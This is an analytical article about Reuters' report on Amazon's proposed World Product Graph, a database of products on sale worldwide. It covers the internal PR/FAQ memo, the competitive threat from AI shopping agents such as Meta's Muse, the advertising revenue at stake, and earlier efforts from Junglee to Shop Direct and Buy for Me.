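# Amazon's World Product Graph: the reported plan to catalogue every product on sale and counter AI shopping agents

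## What did Reuters report, and how firm is it?

World Product Graph is Amazon's internal name for a proposed database of virtually every item on sale in the world, including items Amazon does not stock. Reuters disclosed the proposal on November 13, 2026, the same day The Jerusalem Post published *Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents*. The Reuters reporters had read an internal planning document and spoken to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Amazon has not confirmed that it will build the database, and it told Reuters that the document was an outdated draft.

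A product graph is a database of products, their attributes and the relations between them. An ordinary shop catalogue can hold a vacuum cleaner's price, weight and photograph. A product graph also records which filters fit the vacuum cleaner, which newer model replaces it, and which products are the same machine in another colour. Shoppers often need this information before they buy, but a shop that keeps data only on its own stock can't help them with products it doesn't sell.

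That gap is the commercial reason for the plan. According to the document, customers who want to know how products relate to one another have to do "painstaking research" elsewhere, on brands' sites, review sites and technical forums, or on Google, where far more shoppers begin their research than on Amazon. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Amazon’s World Product Graph*, an article for the trade site TechRepublic, imagines a shopper who picks a vacuum cleaner with Amazon's help and then buys it somewhere else. Amazon would lose the sale, but the research would have happened on its site.

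Reuters also describes the database as a defence against AI shopping agents, which are software that searches, compares or buys products on a user's behalf, often on websites the software's maker does not own. Someone who asks such an agent for a cheap printer may get one from any of several shops without ever opening Amazon's site. Amazon's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping (formerly Rufus), often gives inaccurate information, according to the document, and fuller product data is meant to help it. Under the plan, other companies' agents might also use the database. TecStudio's *Amazon estuda catálogo de produtos de toda a internet* (2026), a Brazilian summary of the coverage, relays the reasoning that if Amazon holds one of the largest collections of product data anywhere, outside agents may consult it. This is slightly at odds with the defensive aim, because an agent that consults Amazon's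 index can still send its user to another shop.

Amazon would fill the database in two ways. In the first, some brands and retailers would send it their data continuously. Companies usually do this with a product feed, a structured file or data stream with a separate field for each detail, such as name, price or size. Amazon already uses feeds in Shop Direct, a feature that shows products from other shops and links to them. Feeds reduce merchants' work and make the data more accurate, according to *Amazon makes it easier for brands to drive sales*, a note on the feature by the research firm EMARKETER.

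The other way is crawling, which means automatically fetching web pages to collect what is on them, as search engines do. A crawler can collect public pages without the seller having to send Amazon a feed. Amazon's staff wrote in the document that the project "depends on discovering how brands organize their products on their own websites". Reuters takes this to mean that Amazon would both accept data from willing companies and crawl other retailers' sites on its own.

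### The PR/FAQ format

Reuters read a PR/FAQ, Amazon's term for a planning memo written as a future press release, with questions and answers attached. These memos are typically six pages long and make the business case for a new product or service. Dave Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, said in an interview for the Amazon Chronicles newsletter post *Working Backwards* that the first page is a press release, "as if you were launching the product tomorrow", and the next five contain the questions.

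The method is at least twenty years old. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, described it in *Working Backwards*, a 2006 post on his blog, All Things Distributed. Teams start with the documents they would need on launch day and work back towards the engineering. They first write the press release, which states what the product does and why it exists. Next they write a list of questions, including those colleagues raised when they read the press release. They then describe in detail what a customer would do with the product, using mock-ups of each screen or samples of code, and finally draft the user manual. Vogels presents this as a way to clarify what to build before building it.

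A PR/FAQ covers only the first half of that sequence. Amazon may have changed the later steps since 2006, but the order helps to explain why a memo can contain plenty of detail about the customer but little about how the system would work. This may be part of why Reuters could not learn how Amazon would crawl other shops.

The memo is also a request to management. In *Amazon Narratives* (Bryar, Carr and Chokshi, 2021), a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, former Amazon executives Colin Bryar and Bill Carr tell Sonal Chokshi how these memos are handled. Everyone in the meeting reads in silence for about twenty minutes, then spends the other forty on questions. The memo makes a specific proposal, such as a budget or a launch, and by the end they have either approved it or gone on to debate it. A guide to the format from the analytics company Intent HQ also places the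 PR/FAQ in the "early stages" of a product idea.

A PR/FAQ therefore shows that somebody at Amazon thought an idea was worth writing up and defending, but not that management approved it. Reuters points out that not every PR/FAQ leads to a service. It is hard to judge how often they fail from what Amazon veterans have published, because they mostly write about products that worked. Chokshi said in her first question to her two guests that such accounts tend to leave out the failures.

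The format also affects how to read individual sentences, because staff write the press release as if it were launch day and the problem had been solved. That is probably why the World Product Graph document says of answers about products that "the only way to find them has been to leave Amazon", as if shoppers' difficulties were in the past. Anyone quoting such a memo has to ask whether a line describes something Amazon had already done when it was written or something it hoped to have done by launch.

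The imaginary press release is dated October 1, 2027, which Reuters calls "aspirational". Staff who write these releases choose a date they would like to meet. Reuters could not determine whether this one was realistic even for making the plan public, let alone for having a working database.

### Who claims what

The claims in the Reuters article rest on different kinds of support.

| Claim | Source |
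|---|---|
| The database would cover virtually every item on sale, whether or not Amazon stocks it | The document and unnamed people |
| Brands and retailers would supply data, and Amazon would crawl other shops | The document |
| Coca-Cola and Bayer, among others, have agreed to contribute data | The document; the companies did not respond to Reuters |
| The project belongs to Amazon's Selection & Catalog Systems unit | The document |
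| Amazon is moving staff to get the project started | One unnamed person |
| Amazon could still change the project or drop it, for financial or other reasons | Unnamed people |
| The database could weaken Google's hold on search and help Amazon against Walmart | Reuters's own assessment |

The document is good evidence of what its writers wanted. Nobody disputes that it is genuine, and Amazon acknowledged that it exists by referring to "a brainstorming document such as this one". The document is weaker evidence of what has happened since, for the reason just given about tense. For example, Reuters reports the line on Coca-Cola and Bayer as something already done, and it may well be, but no company has confirmed it.

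The document is more convincing about which unit would do the work. Selection & Catalog Systems is a natural place for a product database, and Reuters names Robert Tekiela, one of the unit's vice presidents, as the project's organizer. Tekiela did not reply when Reuters asked him about it. Having a named unit and executive suggests the project is further along than a loose idea, although any PR/FAQ needs a sponsor.

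Reuters does not say how many people it spoke to. More than one told it that Amazon might modify or abandon the project, so that warning is somewhat better supported than the claim about staff, which comes from a single person. Volunteering this doubt also makes the sources slightly more credible, since people who wanted to inflate the plan would have had little reason to mention it. *Секретный план* (2026), a summary by the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ, also attributes to these people the claim that the project is meant to head off the threat from rival AI shopping agents. In the opening of the article as The Jerusalem Post printed it, Reuters makes that claim in its own voice.

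The largest claims have the least support. Reuters writes that Amazon could "truly become the everything store" or draw shoppers away from rival sites that have far less data, but it doesn't attribute these statements to the document or the unnamed people. They describe what might happen if Amazon carried out the whole plan and it worked.

Reuters says its reporters could not determine whether Amazon will carry out the plan, or when. Nor could they determine how Amazon intended to crawl other companies' sites, or whether it would need to ask permission in every case. These gaps matter because a world catalogue that relied only on willing brands would be much smaller than the one in the document. If many shops refused to let Amazon's crawler in, and Amazon respected the refusal, the catalogue would fall well short of "virtually" every product.

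### Amazon's reply and the staff moves

Amazon told Reuters in a statement that "draft, outdated documents often paint an incomplete picture" and that this one "doesn't necessarily reflect our current plans". It added that it was constantly working on ideas to make its catalogue comprehensive, accurate and helpful to customers.

This falls well short of a denial. Amazon's use of "necessarily" means the document could still match its current plans in part or in full, and the closing remark about a comprehensive catalogue could pass as a mild description of the project. Some evidence does support Amazon's claim that the document is old. In the passages that TecStudio and ПРАЙМ summarize, the assistant is still called Rufus, a name Amazon has since dropped. That evidence is modest, because employees often keep using a product's old name. According to ПРАЙМ, Amazon also told Reuters that the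 document's findings on the assistant's accuracy were well out of date.

But one person said that Amazon is moving staff internally to get the project started. Companies do not usually reassign people to an abandoned idea, so if that account is right, some version of World Product Graph was still active in November 2026. The document's target date was also more than ten months away when Reuters published, so the document was not so old that its timetable was out of date.

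The two accounts can both be true. A team may have written the memo some time ago, won enough support to start recruiting colleagues, and revised the plan along the way. Amazon could then truthfully call the document outdated while the work it proposed went ahead. This seems the most likely reading, but it relies on a single anonymous source. Even by that source's account, Amazon is still recruiting people for the project and could easily drop it.

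### How other outlets retold it

Other outlets published their own versions within two days of the Reuters article, and they differ on how far along Amazon is. The more careful ones described the plan as a possibility. The news aggregator Slashdot wrote that Amazon "is considering" the database (*Amazon's Plan to Index the World's Online Shopping Data*, 2026), and TecStudio used a verb meaning "is studying". Ten days after the report, Ofonagoro still called it an "internal Amazon proposal" that "would gather" data. The headline at the technology site Engadget, *Amazon is reportedly working on a database* (Chen, 2026), implies that work is under way, though it keeps the word "reportedly".

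Other outlets dropped the condition. ПРАЙМ wrote that Amazon "is developing" the project and presented the aspirational date as the planned launch date. It also cited Reuters for the statement that Coca-Cola and Bayer had joined, which Reuters had attributed to the document. The Ukrainian article *Таємний план Amazon* (InternetUA, 2026) was based on another outlet's summary of the Reuters report, and it also says Amazon is "developing" the initiative. Near the end, it says "sources confirm" that staff changes are under way, although Reuters attributed this to one person and did not confirm it. Reuters is partly to blame, because its first sentence presents a "secret plan" with much more confidence than the rest of its report supports.

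All of these articles are based, directly or indirectly, on the same Reuters report, so they don't independently confirm it. Where a later article says Amazon "is building" a database of the world's products, the evidence supports only that Amazon "has planned" one. The stronger claim would need evidence that part of the system exists, such as a crawler collecting data from other shops' pages for this purpose, or confirmation from a brand that its data is being added.

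## Why would Amazon want data on products it does not sell?

The argument in the World Product Graph document begins with shoppers' habits, not with AI. Amazon's staff wrote that the company "cannot be the go-destination for every shopping mission" while customers have to leave it to do their research. A shopping mission is retail jargon for whatever a person sets out to do, such as replacing a broken vacuum cleaner. A customer who leaves to do research may still order from Amazon afterwards, but will have chosen the product on another site.

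Stocking more products would not entirely solve this. A customer may need ink for a printer that Amazon has never sold. Amazon may well stock a cartridge that fits, but it can't tell the customer so unless its database includes the printer. Another shopper may be choosing between two coffee machines, one of which is sold only on its maker's own site. Without data on that machine, Amazon can't compare the two. In both cases, data on a product Amazon doesn't sell could help it sell one that it does. And people who often have to go to Google for answers may start there next time, even for things that Amazon stocks.

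The argument is missing a step, at least in the passages that Reuters quotes. Research on other sites costs Amazon money only if some of the shoppers who leave then buy elsewhere, or buy less when they come back. The quoted passages contain no estimate of either.

### Where shoppers start

The Reuters article, as The Jerusalem Post printed it, gives two sets of figures from a 2025 research report by the investment bank Morgan Stanley.

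| Where people start | Google | Amazon | Walmart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shoppers beginning to research a product | 57% | 16% | not cited |
| Searches by customers who know exactly which product they want | 23% | 41% | 18% |

The top row covers people who are still deciding what to buy and might search for "best vacuum cleaner for dog hair". More than three times as many of them go to Google as to Amazon. The bottom row covers people who have already decided and want a price and a delivery date. Amazon is well ahead of both Google and Walmart with this group.

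Shoppers choose a product between those two points, and Amazon sees an opportunity there. Amazon is already the most common place to look for a known item, but only a minor one for deciding what to buy. Someone who decides on Google will probably see offers from several shops, and Amazon then has to win back a customer it might have kept. If Amazon could answer more of the early questions, some of the 57% might never go to Google.

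These figures record where people start, so they don't measure how many sales are at stake. Many shoppers who start on Google presumably finish on Amazon. As Reuters words them, the top row counts shoppers and the bottom row counts searches, so the gap between them can be estimated only roughly. The figures also date from 2025, and Reuters cites no share for AI assistants in either row.

### What an outside agent costs Amazon when Amazon still gets the sale

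Google sends people to Amazon, where they look around before they buy. An AI shopping agent may send only an order, which can cost Amazon money even though it makes the sale.

A shopper wants a vacuum cleaner for under $200. If she searches Amazon herself, she gets a page of results that includes ads sellers have paid for. She opens a few results, reads the reviews, and perhaps adds filters or a mop she hadn't planned to buy. If she asks an agent instead, it runs the search, picks a vacuum cleaner and places the order. Amazon earns the same margin or commission on the vacuum cleaner either way.

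When an AI agent does the shopping, nobody looks at Amazon's advertisements. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*, describes this danger in the case of Muse, an agent that Meta released in early September 2026 and that bypasses the usual visit to Amazon's site or app. An agent may well load a page that contains sponsored listings, but sellers buy those listings to influence a person. If the agent ignores them, Amazon has fewer clicks to charge for. If it clicks on them, sellers are paying to reach software, and they will probably bid less for the space once they notice.

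Amazon would also lose impulse purchases such as the mop. These depend on somebody looking at a screen, and an agent told to buy a vacuum cleaner will usually buy only that. It is hard to say how much this would cost Amazon. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the average purchase through Muse is more than $200, but that figure doesn't show what else the same people would have added if they had browsed themselves.

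Amazon also learns less about its customer. When she shops for herself, it can record what she searched for, which machines she looked at and which she rejected. When an agent orders for her, Amazon may get little more than the final choice, an address and a payment. The company behind the agent learns the rest, including her budget and why she wanted a new vacuum cleaner. A shop can use this knowledge to recommend products and target advertisements, so losing it makes the other two losses worse.

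The sale itself also becomes less secure, because the agent can go to another shop next time. Ofonagoro argues that independent agents in general force Amazon to compete for influence over which products people discover, where before it could concentrate on the final sale. Herrera reports that Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy have signed up as partners for Muse, so the agent has other places to take an order.

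A product graph would address only part of this. It could help Amazon keep shoppers who have a question while using Amazon. It would do much less about shoppers who never open Amazon and send an agent instead, unless better answers persuaded them to use Amazon's own assistant or their agents began using Amazon's data.

### The advertising money at risk

Amazon's advertising revenue was $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 11% more than a year earlier (Xinhua, *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines*, 2026). *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026) puts the total for the twelve months to September 30 at $78.0 billion, based on Amazon's supplemental figures. Two quarters earlier, the twelve-month total was just over $70 billion (Amazon, first-quarter results, 2026).

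Advertising made up only 9.7% of Amazon's net sales in the quarter, but it matters much more to profit than to sales. Amazon's shops and advertising both belong to its North America and International segments. Amazon's third-quarter results (2026) give operating income of $8.7 billion for North America and $1.6 billion for International. The total, $10.3 billion, is a little over half of Amazon's advertising revenue. Amazon doesn't disclose how much of that revenue is profit, but showing an advertisement costs far less than shipping a parcel. If Amazon keeps 55 cents or more of each advertising dollar as profit, everything else in the two segments combined loses money.

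Only part of this revenue depends on people browsing Amazon's shop. The total also includes video ads on Prime Video and display ads on other companies' sites. Agents therefore threaten less than $78 billion a year, but outsiders can't calculate how much less because, as Rijo notes, Amazon does not break down the total.

The third-quarter figure also looked weak, which made some investors wonder whether outside AI agents were the cause. Excluding exchange-rate effects, advertising revenue grew 22% year over year in each of the four quarters to March 2026 and 26% in the second quarter, but only 12% in the third. Amazon mainly blamed the timing of Prime Day, its summer sales event, which moved from July to June in most of its large markets and shifted advertising revenue into the second quarter. On the earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy said outside agents were not the cause.

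The numbers mostly support him. Combining the second and third quarters removes most of the effect of moving Prime Day. Advertising revenue for the two quarters rose about 18%, from $33.4 billion in 2025 to $39.5 billion in 2026, which is well above 11% but below the earlier 22%. Muse is also unlikely to have caused the slowdown, because Meta released it less than four weeks before the quarter ended and Amazon blocked it that same month. Amazon expects growth in the high teens for the fourth quarter. If growth falls well short of that, the timing of Prime Day won't explain it, and the question about agents will be harder to dismiss.

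### How much shopping goes through AI

The best recent evidence comes from the 2026 US holiday season, and the most detailed part is from the software company Adobe. Many retailers use Adobe's analytics software on their websites, so Adobe can see where visitors came from and what they bought. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), published on December 1, draws on more than a trillion visits to US retail sites. Adobe counts a visit as AI traffic when a person reaches a shop's page by clicking a link in an AI chat service or browser.

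By that measure, AI traffic on Cyber Monday was 91% higher than a year earlier and nearly fifteen times as high as two years earlier. Growth is still fast but has slowed sharply, since traffic grew almost eightfold in the first year and nearly doubled in the second.

Visitors from AI have also become more valuable. On Cyber Monday, their visits were 72% more likely than others to end in a purchase, up from 17% a year earlier. Revenue per visit was 103% higher, up from 35%. The holiday sales do not seem to fully explain this, because *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) reports similar results from Adobe for September, when AI visits were 90% more likely to end in a purchase and brought in 83% more revenue per visit.

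Some of the advantage in Adobe's data must come from who clicks, so the figures don't show that AI makes people buy. Someone who asks a chatbot which stroller to get and then clicks on its suggestion is probably closer to buying than someone who taps an advertisement on social media, and Adobe's comparison group includes social media, email and paid search. Visitors from AI also spent 94% more time on the site than other visitors and viewed 47% more pages, so they still did a good deal of their research there, where they could see the retailer's advertisements. This kind of AI traffic threatens a retailer much less than an agent that does the browsing itself.

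Adobe also doesn't publish AI's share of all visits or all sales, which would matter most here. Without it, we can't tell from the growth rates how big the channel is. If one visit in a hundred came from AI, those visits would bring in about 2% of revenue at Adobe's rates. If one in ten did, they would bring in about 18%. Adobe does give shares of Cyber Monday revenue for some other channels: 31.5% for paid search, 25.1% for affiliates and partners, and 4.5% for social media. Its method also misses anyone who reads a chatbot's answer and later goes to the shop directly, or who buys without clicking through to a shop.

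Other sources do give shares, but they range from more than half to almost nothing, depending on what they count. In September, EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) reported a survey by the marketing software company Impact in which 69% of US consumers planned to use AI in their holiday shopping. The most popular uses were finding deals, comparing prices and summarizing promotions. People often don't do what they tell a survey they will, but the eventual figure was not so far off. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy.

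One in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026). This is the closest thing to an update of the Morgan Stanley research figures, and it is higher than the 16% who began their research on Amazon in 2025. The comparison is loose, since the two figures cover different periods and probably rest on different questions. "AI" could also include shops' own assistants, including Amazon's.

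Almost nobody lets an agent place the order. Manic estimates that agents placed about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday, or 0.016%. The true share could be somewhat higher, because an agent working through a person's own browser can be hard to tell apart from the person, but it would have to be more than sixty times higher to reach 1%.

Forecasts in dollars can give the opposite impression. The Agile Brand Guide's article *Record Cyber Week Expected to Deliver $75.8B* (2026) takes that figure for "AI-driven" sales from a forecast by Salesforce, a business software company. *Black Friday 2026 could be the biggest shopping week ever seen* (Hale, 2026) reports that the same forecast put total sales at $357 billion, so Salesforce expected AI to "drive" about 21% of sales. That is more than a thousand times the share of orders that agents placed on Black Friday, so "AI-driven" must cover much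 more than purchases by agents. It may well include any sale in which a shop's own software recommended the product.

### The case that the threat is small

Jassy played down the threat from outside shopping agents on Amazon's October 29, 2026 earnings call, saying that few customers do much shopping through them yet. He blamed the agents, which he called "still not great" and no easier to use than a shop's own site. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that Jassy expects Amazon to work with what he calls horizontal agents, general assistants that shop across many stores. But he believes that most people who use an agent to shop on Amazon will use Alexa for Shopping, because it already has their purchase history, shipping address and payment details.

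More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the past twelve months, and their interactions with it grew 570% in a year. Muse had about 10 million users in the US and Canada by late October, and Zuckerberg said that a little over a quarter of them had used it for shopping. If each of those roughly 2.5 million people had spent $200, the total would be about $500 million. Amazon's North America segment had sales of $112.9 billion in the third quarter alone, more than two hundred times as much.

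There is also little sign that Amazon's shops are losing customers. The number of items they sold grew 15% in the first quarter of 2026, which Jassy called the fastest growth since the end of the covid lockdowns. In the third quarter Amazon's total sales grew 12%, and would have grown about 16% if Prime Day had not moved, although much of that growth came from its cloud business.

Jassy made his claim about how few people buy this way a month before Black Friday, and the figure of one order in 6,150 strongly supports it. His explanation is weaker, because Amazon had blocked Muse from its site about a month before he spoke, and that block was part of the reason shopping on Amazon through Muse was a poor experience.

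Some of the figures for Alexa for Shopping are also weaker evidence than they seem. Jassy said that US customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't. The assistant may persuade them to buy more, but it is at least as likely that people use it when they are making a large or complicated purchase. The 400 million figure is the number of customers who used the assistant at any point in a year, which could include someone who asked it a single question, whereas people have to set up Muse before they can use it.

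The main reason not to extrapolate from the present numbers is how quickly the market is changing. Muse reached 10 million users in less than two months. By the end of November, when it was less than three months old, it was placing 53% of all orders made by AI agents, according to data from the fraud-prevention company Forter in The Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). Some analysts take the risk seriously. Constantin mentions a research note by Justin Post of Bank of America as an example of the view that Muse is a test for Amazon.

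Jassy was also talking only about people who buy through an outside agent, and there are very few of them so far. In the World Product Graph document, Amazon's staff were writing about people who go elsewhere to decide what to buy. There were already a great many of these in 2025, most of them on Google, and more than half of Black Friday shoppers now use AI to help them decide. Amazon therefore has good reason to want the data even if it is right that agents aren't yet taking its orders, because its weakness at the research stage is older than Muse and would remain if Muse failed.

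## What had Amazon already built towards this?

Amazon has tried on and off since 1998 to answer questions about other shops' products. It began by buying Junglee, whose software collected product details from other websites. Later projects differed in how much of the market they covered and what they recorded about each product. World Product Graph would go further than any of them on both counts.

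### Junglee and Shop the Web

Junglee's founders started the company in June 1996, using technology from their doctoral research at Stanford. Their software took product information directly from many merchants' sites and put it into one database. Junglee used the software to run a shopping guide for the computer maker Compaq, whose customers opened the guide with a button on their keyboards. According to InternetNews' *E-Commerce Button on Compaq Keyboard Takes Users to Shopping Guide*, a shopper who chose outerwear saw products from seven merchants and more than seventy brands, and could sort them by merchant, name or price.

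Amazon announced on August 4, 1998 that it had agreed to buy Junglee for about 1.6 million of its own shares and to take over Junglee's stock options, according to Amazon's *Innovators PlanetAll and Junglee to Enrich Customers' E-Commerce Experience* (1998). The announcement gives only a combined value of about $280 million for Junglee and PlanetAll, an online address book that Amazon agreed to buy the same day. The Los Angeles Times' *Amazon.com Will Buy Two Firms to Build Web Commerce* (1998) put Junglee's share at $180 million, which is close to the value of 1.6 million Amazon shares at that day's closing price, about $176 million.

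Amazon was buying Junglee, whose shopping guide listed more than 15 million items. Amazon's own shop offered just over 3 million titles, mainly books and music. David Risher, a senior vice president at Amazon, told the Los Angeles Times that its site would eventually become a kind of personalized shopping mall. James McQuivey, an analyst at Forrester Research, hoped Amazon would not try to become "the big shopping center of the Web", because he thought this would dilute its brand.

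Amazon used the technology for a feature called Shop the Web, which did badly. Mark Gimein tried it a year after the announcement for Salon's *Why won't Amazon help you compare prices?* (1999). He found the link at the bottom of Amazon's front page and searched for a Sony video camera that Amazon was selling for $799.94. Shop the Web listed one other shop, which charged 94 cents less, and did not show that Amazon sold the camera too. A rival comparison service found the same model for $749.95 and $649.99, although Gimein suspected the lower price was a mistake.

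The camera was one of the better results. Shop the Web could not find Lego sets that Gimein had picked from Amazon's own catalogue, and it had no category for books. Junglee's founder, Rakesh Mathur, had left Amazon the month before, although Amazon had said when announcing the deal that all of Junglee's founders would stay. Gimein disclosed that Salon had a business relationship with Amazon's competitor barnesandnoble.com, but bias is unlikely to explain faults as specific as the ones he lists.

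His findings may simply reflect poor software, as the missing Lego sets suggest. Amazon may also have been reluctant to help its customers find lower prices elsewhere, which could explain why there was no category for books, the main thing it sold. Skeptics had doubted from the start that a large online shop could offer unbiased price comparisons.

Gimein thought Amazon was wrong to lose interest. If Amazon didn't sell a product, it would help the customer by pointing to a seller who did, and if it had the best price, it would make the sale. If its price was a dollar or two above the lowest, he suspected that many customers wouldn't bother to leave. Even a customer who found a much better deal elsewhere would probably come back to Amazon to check prices next time. The World Product Graph document relies on much the same reasoning. The claim that customers would come back after finding a much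 better deal is doubtful, because a customer who keeps finding better deals elsewhere may start going there first.

Eight weeks after Gimein's article, Amazon tried again with All Products Search, a search engine for anything on sale online. Amazon (1999) promised that shoppers could find any product "even if Amazon.com or a zShops seller doesn't have it". The results showed which items were available from Amazon and which from other merchants, correcting at least one fault in Shop the Web. In the announcement, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said, "if we don't have it, we'll still try to help you find it." Amazon's staff would later propose something very close to this in the World Product Graph document.

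On the same day, Amazon launched zShops, which let outside sellers open stores on Amazon's own site. Both features addressed gaps in Amazon's range, but All Products Search could send a shopper to another website, whereas zShops kept the purchase on Amazon. Amazon went on to build much of its business on outside sellers, which gave it a good commercial reason to put less effort into searching the rest of the web.

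Amazon brought back the Junglee name in India in February 2012 for a price-comparison site. Kinetz (2012), in *Amazon makes India debut with Junglee.com*, reported that the site offered 12 million products from more than 14,000 brands, and that customers had to buy most of them from other retailers. Amazon didn't open its own Indian shop until the following year, so it had few local sales to lose by sending people elsewhere.

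The World Product Graph would record more about each product than Junglee did. Descriptions of Junglee from the time mention merchants, brands, prices and colours, but not links between products, such as which ink fits which printer. According to the World Product Graph document, shoppers leave Amazon to look up these links.

### The Product Graph team

In the late 2010s, the computer scientist Xin Luna Dong led Amazon's Product Graph team, whose stated mission was to answer any question about products. The team used machine learning to extract facts from product listings and connect them, so that software could look up answers that no seller had written down in one place.

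In practice, the team's graph covered only what Amazon sold. This was a sensible start, because Amazon already had the listings, reviews and records of what people searched for and bought. But shoppers also ask about products Amazon doesn't sell, so the team could not fully carry out its mission. Dong later left for Meta. World Product Graph would apply the team's approach to the wider market that Junglee's software had searched, and would need far more data from outside Amazon.

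### Project Starfish

In July 2025, Business Insider reported, citing internal documents, that Amazon was already collecting such data in a project code-named Starfish. According to Drecksler's (2025) summary, *Amazon’s secret Starfish project aims to become the world’s product source*, Amazon wanted to become the best source of information on "all products worldwide", including those it didn't sell. AI models would combine material from sources such as other companies' websites and images into "complete, correct, and consistent product information globally".

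Much of the work was editing product listings. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, would fill in missing details, correct errors, and rewrite titles and descriptions to suit the customer. Amazon wanted to make listing easier for the outside sellers on its marketplace, who otherwise write all this themselves. Drecksler suggests that they might eventually be able to publish a listing with a single click.

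The Starfish document also included an estimate of the data's value, which is missing from the published passages of the World Product Graph document. Amazon's staff expected to collect information from 200,000 outside brand websites in 2025. They thought Starfish would add $7.5 billion that year to gross merchandise value, the total price of everything customers buy through Amazon, including from outside sellers. They expected the increase to come partly from a wider selection and partly from more complete listings, which make shoppers more likely to buy. Amazon's own income would rise by less than $7.5 billion, because it keeps only fees on what other sellers sell. The forecast may also have been too high, since people who want a project to go ahead tend to forecast generously.

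Starfish and the World Product Graph look very similar. Both were meant to cover practically every product in the world, whether or not Amazon sold it, and both relied on collecting data from brands' websites. They could be the same project under a new name, perhaps with a new budget.

But the published descriptions of Starfish are about improving product pages, while the World Product Graph document is about answering questions on how products relate to one another. In the later document, brands also send Amazon data continuously, whereas the Starfish summary mentions only what Amazon would collect and generate itself. The Starfish forecasts were for 2025, and the imaginary launch of World Product Graph is in October 2027.

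The documents' ages don't help much, because the World Product Graph memo is hard to date. It calls Amazon's assistant Rufus, a name Amazon was still using in its own announcements in March 2026, so the memo could date from 2025, close to the Starfish documents, or from well into 2026.

No source so far settles whether these are one project or two. My best reading of the evidence would be a middle course

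Starfish may supply the machinery for collecting and cleaning up data, while World Product Graph may be a larger product that Amazon's staff want to build with it. That would explain why the two share so much but have different aims. Only Amazon or a document that mentions both names could confirm this.

### Shop Direct and Buy for Me

Shoppers can already see part of what Amazon has collected. Amazon introduced Shop Direct in February 2025, according to Retail Brew's *Amazon expands Shop Direct with three new partners* (2026). When someone in the US searches Amazon for a product it doesn't sell, the results may include offers from other shops, labelled "Shop Direct" and with the shop's name. If the shopper taps the button, Amazon warns her that she is leaving its site and sends her to the other shop's page to buy the product there.

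Amazon began testing Buy for Me with some US customers in April 2025. For these purchases the shopper stays on Amazon, as Amazon describes:

1. She taps "Buy for Me" and sees Amazon's usual checkout page.
2. She confirms the address, taxes, shipping fees and payment method.
3. Amazon's AI agent goes to the other shop's website and places the order with her encrypted payment and shipping details.
4. She receives the shop's order confirmation and can track the order in her Amazon account.

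The other shop receives the customer's name and address, ships the product and handles any return or complaint. It gets a sale, but she hasn't browsed its website. With Buy for Me, other shops therefore lose some of what Amazon loses to outside agents, including the chance to sell her something else.

Amanda Doerr, Amazon's vice president of Core Shopping, told Retail Brew that an assistant that covered only one store wouldn't be very useful. She said customers like Shop Direct when they want a particular brand, because they can find it and compare it with the rest of the selection. Gimein makes a similar case for Shop the Web, but Shop Direct shows products that Amazon doesn't sell, so Amazon is seldom in the awkward position of telling a customer that another shop has the same item for less.

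The number of products has grown rapidly. The figures below are Amazon's own, and the early ones for Buy for Me come from PPC Land's *Amazon AI scraping project creates unauthorized listings for small brands*.

| Date | Shop Direct | Buy for Me |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, 2025 | no figure | 65,000 products |
| November 2025 | no figure | more than 500,000 products |
| March 2026 | more than 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants | tens of millions of products |
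| November 2026 | hundreds of millions of products "discovered" since launch | no figure |

The November 2026 figure is harder to interpret than the others. *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026) reports it as the number of outside products that tens of millions of customers have discovered since the feature began. *Amazon’s Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* (Thompson, 2026) treats it as the number on view now. A running total could include products that shops have since withdrawn, so the March count is the latest clear measure of size. It is also the latest count that comes with a number of merchants, and Digital Commerce 360's *Amazon opens up new AI-enabled Buy for Me, Shop Direct options* (2026) dates it to March 11.

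By March, Amazon had referred customers to other shops "millions of times". If that means fewer than ten million referrals, there was less than one for every ten products in Shop Direct, so most of the products had probably never led to a referral.

Amazon announced on March 11 that merchants could now join through product feeds from outside services such as Feedonomics and Salsify. It had more than 100 million products by then, so it must have obtained most of them in some other way. Some merchants had asked to take part, but shops' public web pages are the likeliest source for a catalogue of that size. Amazon may have used Starfish to collect the data from them. PPC Land links Starfish to Buy for Me and to complaints from small brands that Amazon had listed them without their consent.

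Amazon has since made it easier for shops to send their data themselves. Doerr said in March that a self-service portal would follow within weeks, but Schock reported its launch only on November 4. A merchant opens a free account, proves it owns its website, and shares its catalogue through a feed service or a direct connection to Amazon's systems. It still sets its own prices and can leave at any time. In return, according to Thompson, Amazon receives a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use the catalogue data and create derivative works from it. A product graph could well count as a derivative work.

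Shop Direct is the closest thing Amazon has to a working part of World Product Graph, although Amazon hasn't said the two are connected. It already combines the plan's two data sources, feeds and data Amazon collects itself, and covers products Amazon doesn't stock. But it serves only US customers and mainly shows them where they can buy something. To answer the questions in the World Product Graph document, Amazon would also have to work out how those hundred million products relate to one another and to everything in its own shop.

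## How is a graph of the world's products built?

Amazon has not published a design for World Product Graph, so outsiders don't know exactly how it would work. But the methods such a database needs are well known, partly because Amazon's researchers have published many of them. Dong (2018) describes the whole process in *Challenges and Innovations in Building a Product Knowledge Graph*, a set of slides from her time at Amazon. Software collects data from Amazon's catalogue and from web pages, converts it to a common format, identifies records that describe the same thing, and removes errors.

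She also explains in her slides why products are hard to catalogue. No major source covers them, and Wikipedia is little help. Much of the useful information is in sellers' descriptions, and some sellers game the system. New products appear every day, in so many categories that defining them all by hand would take enormous work.

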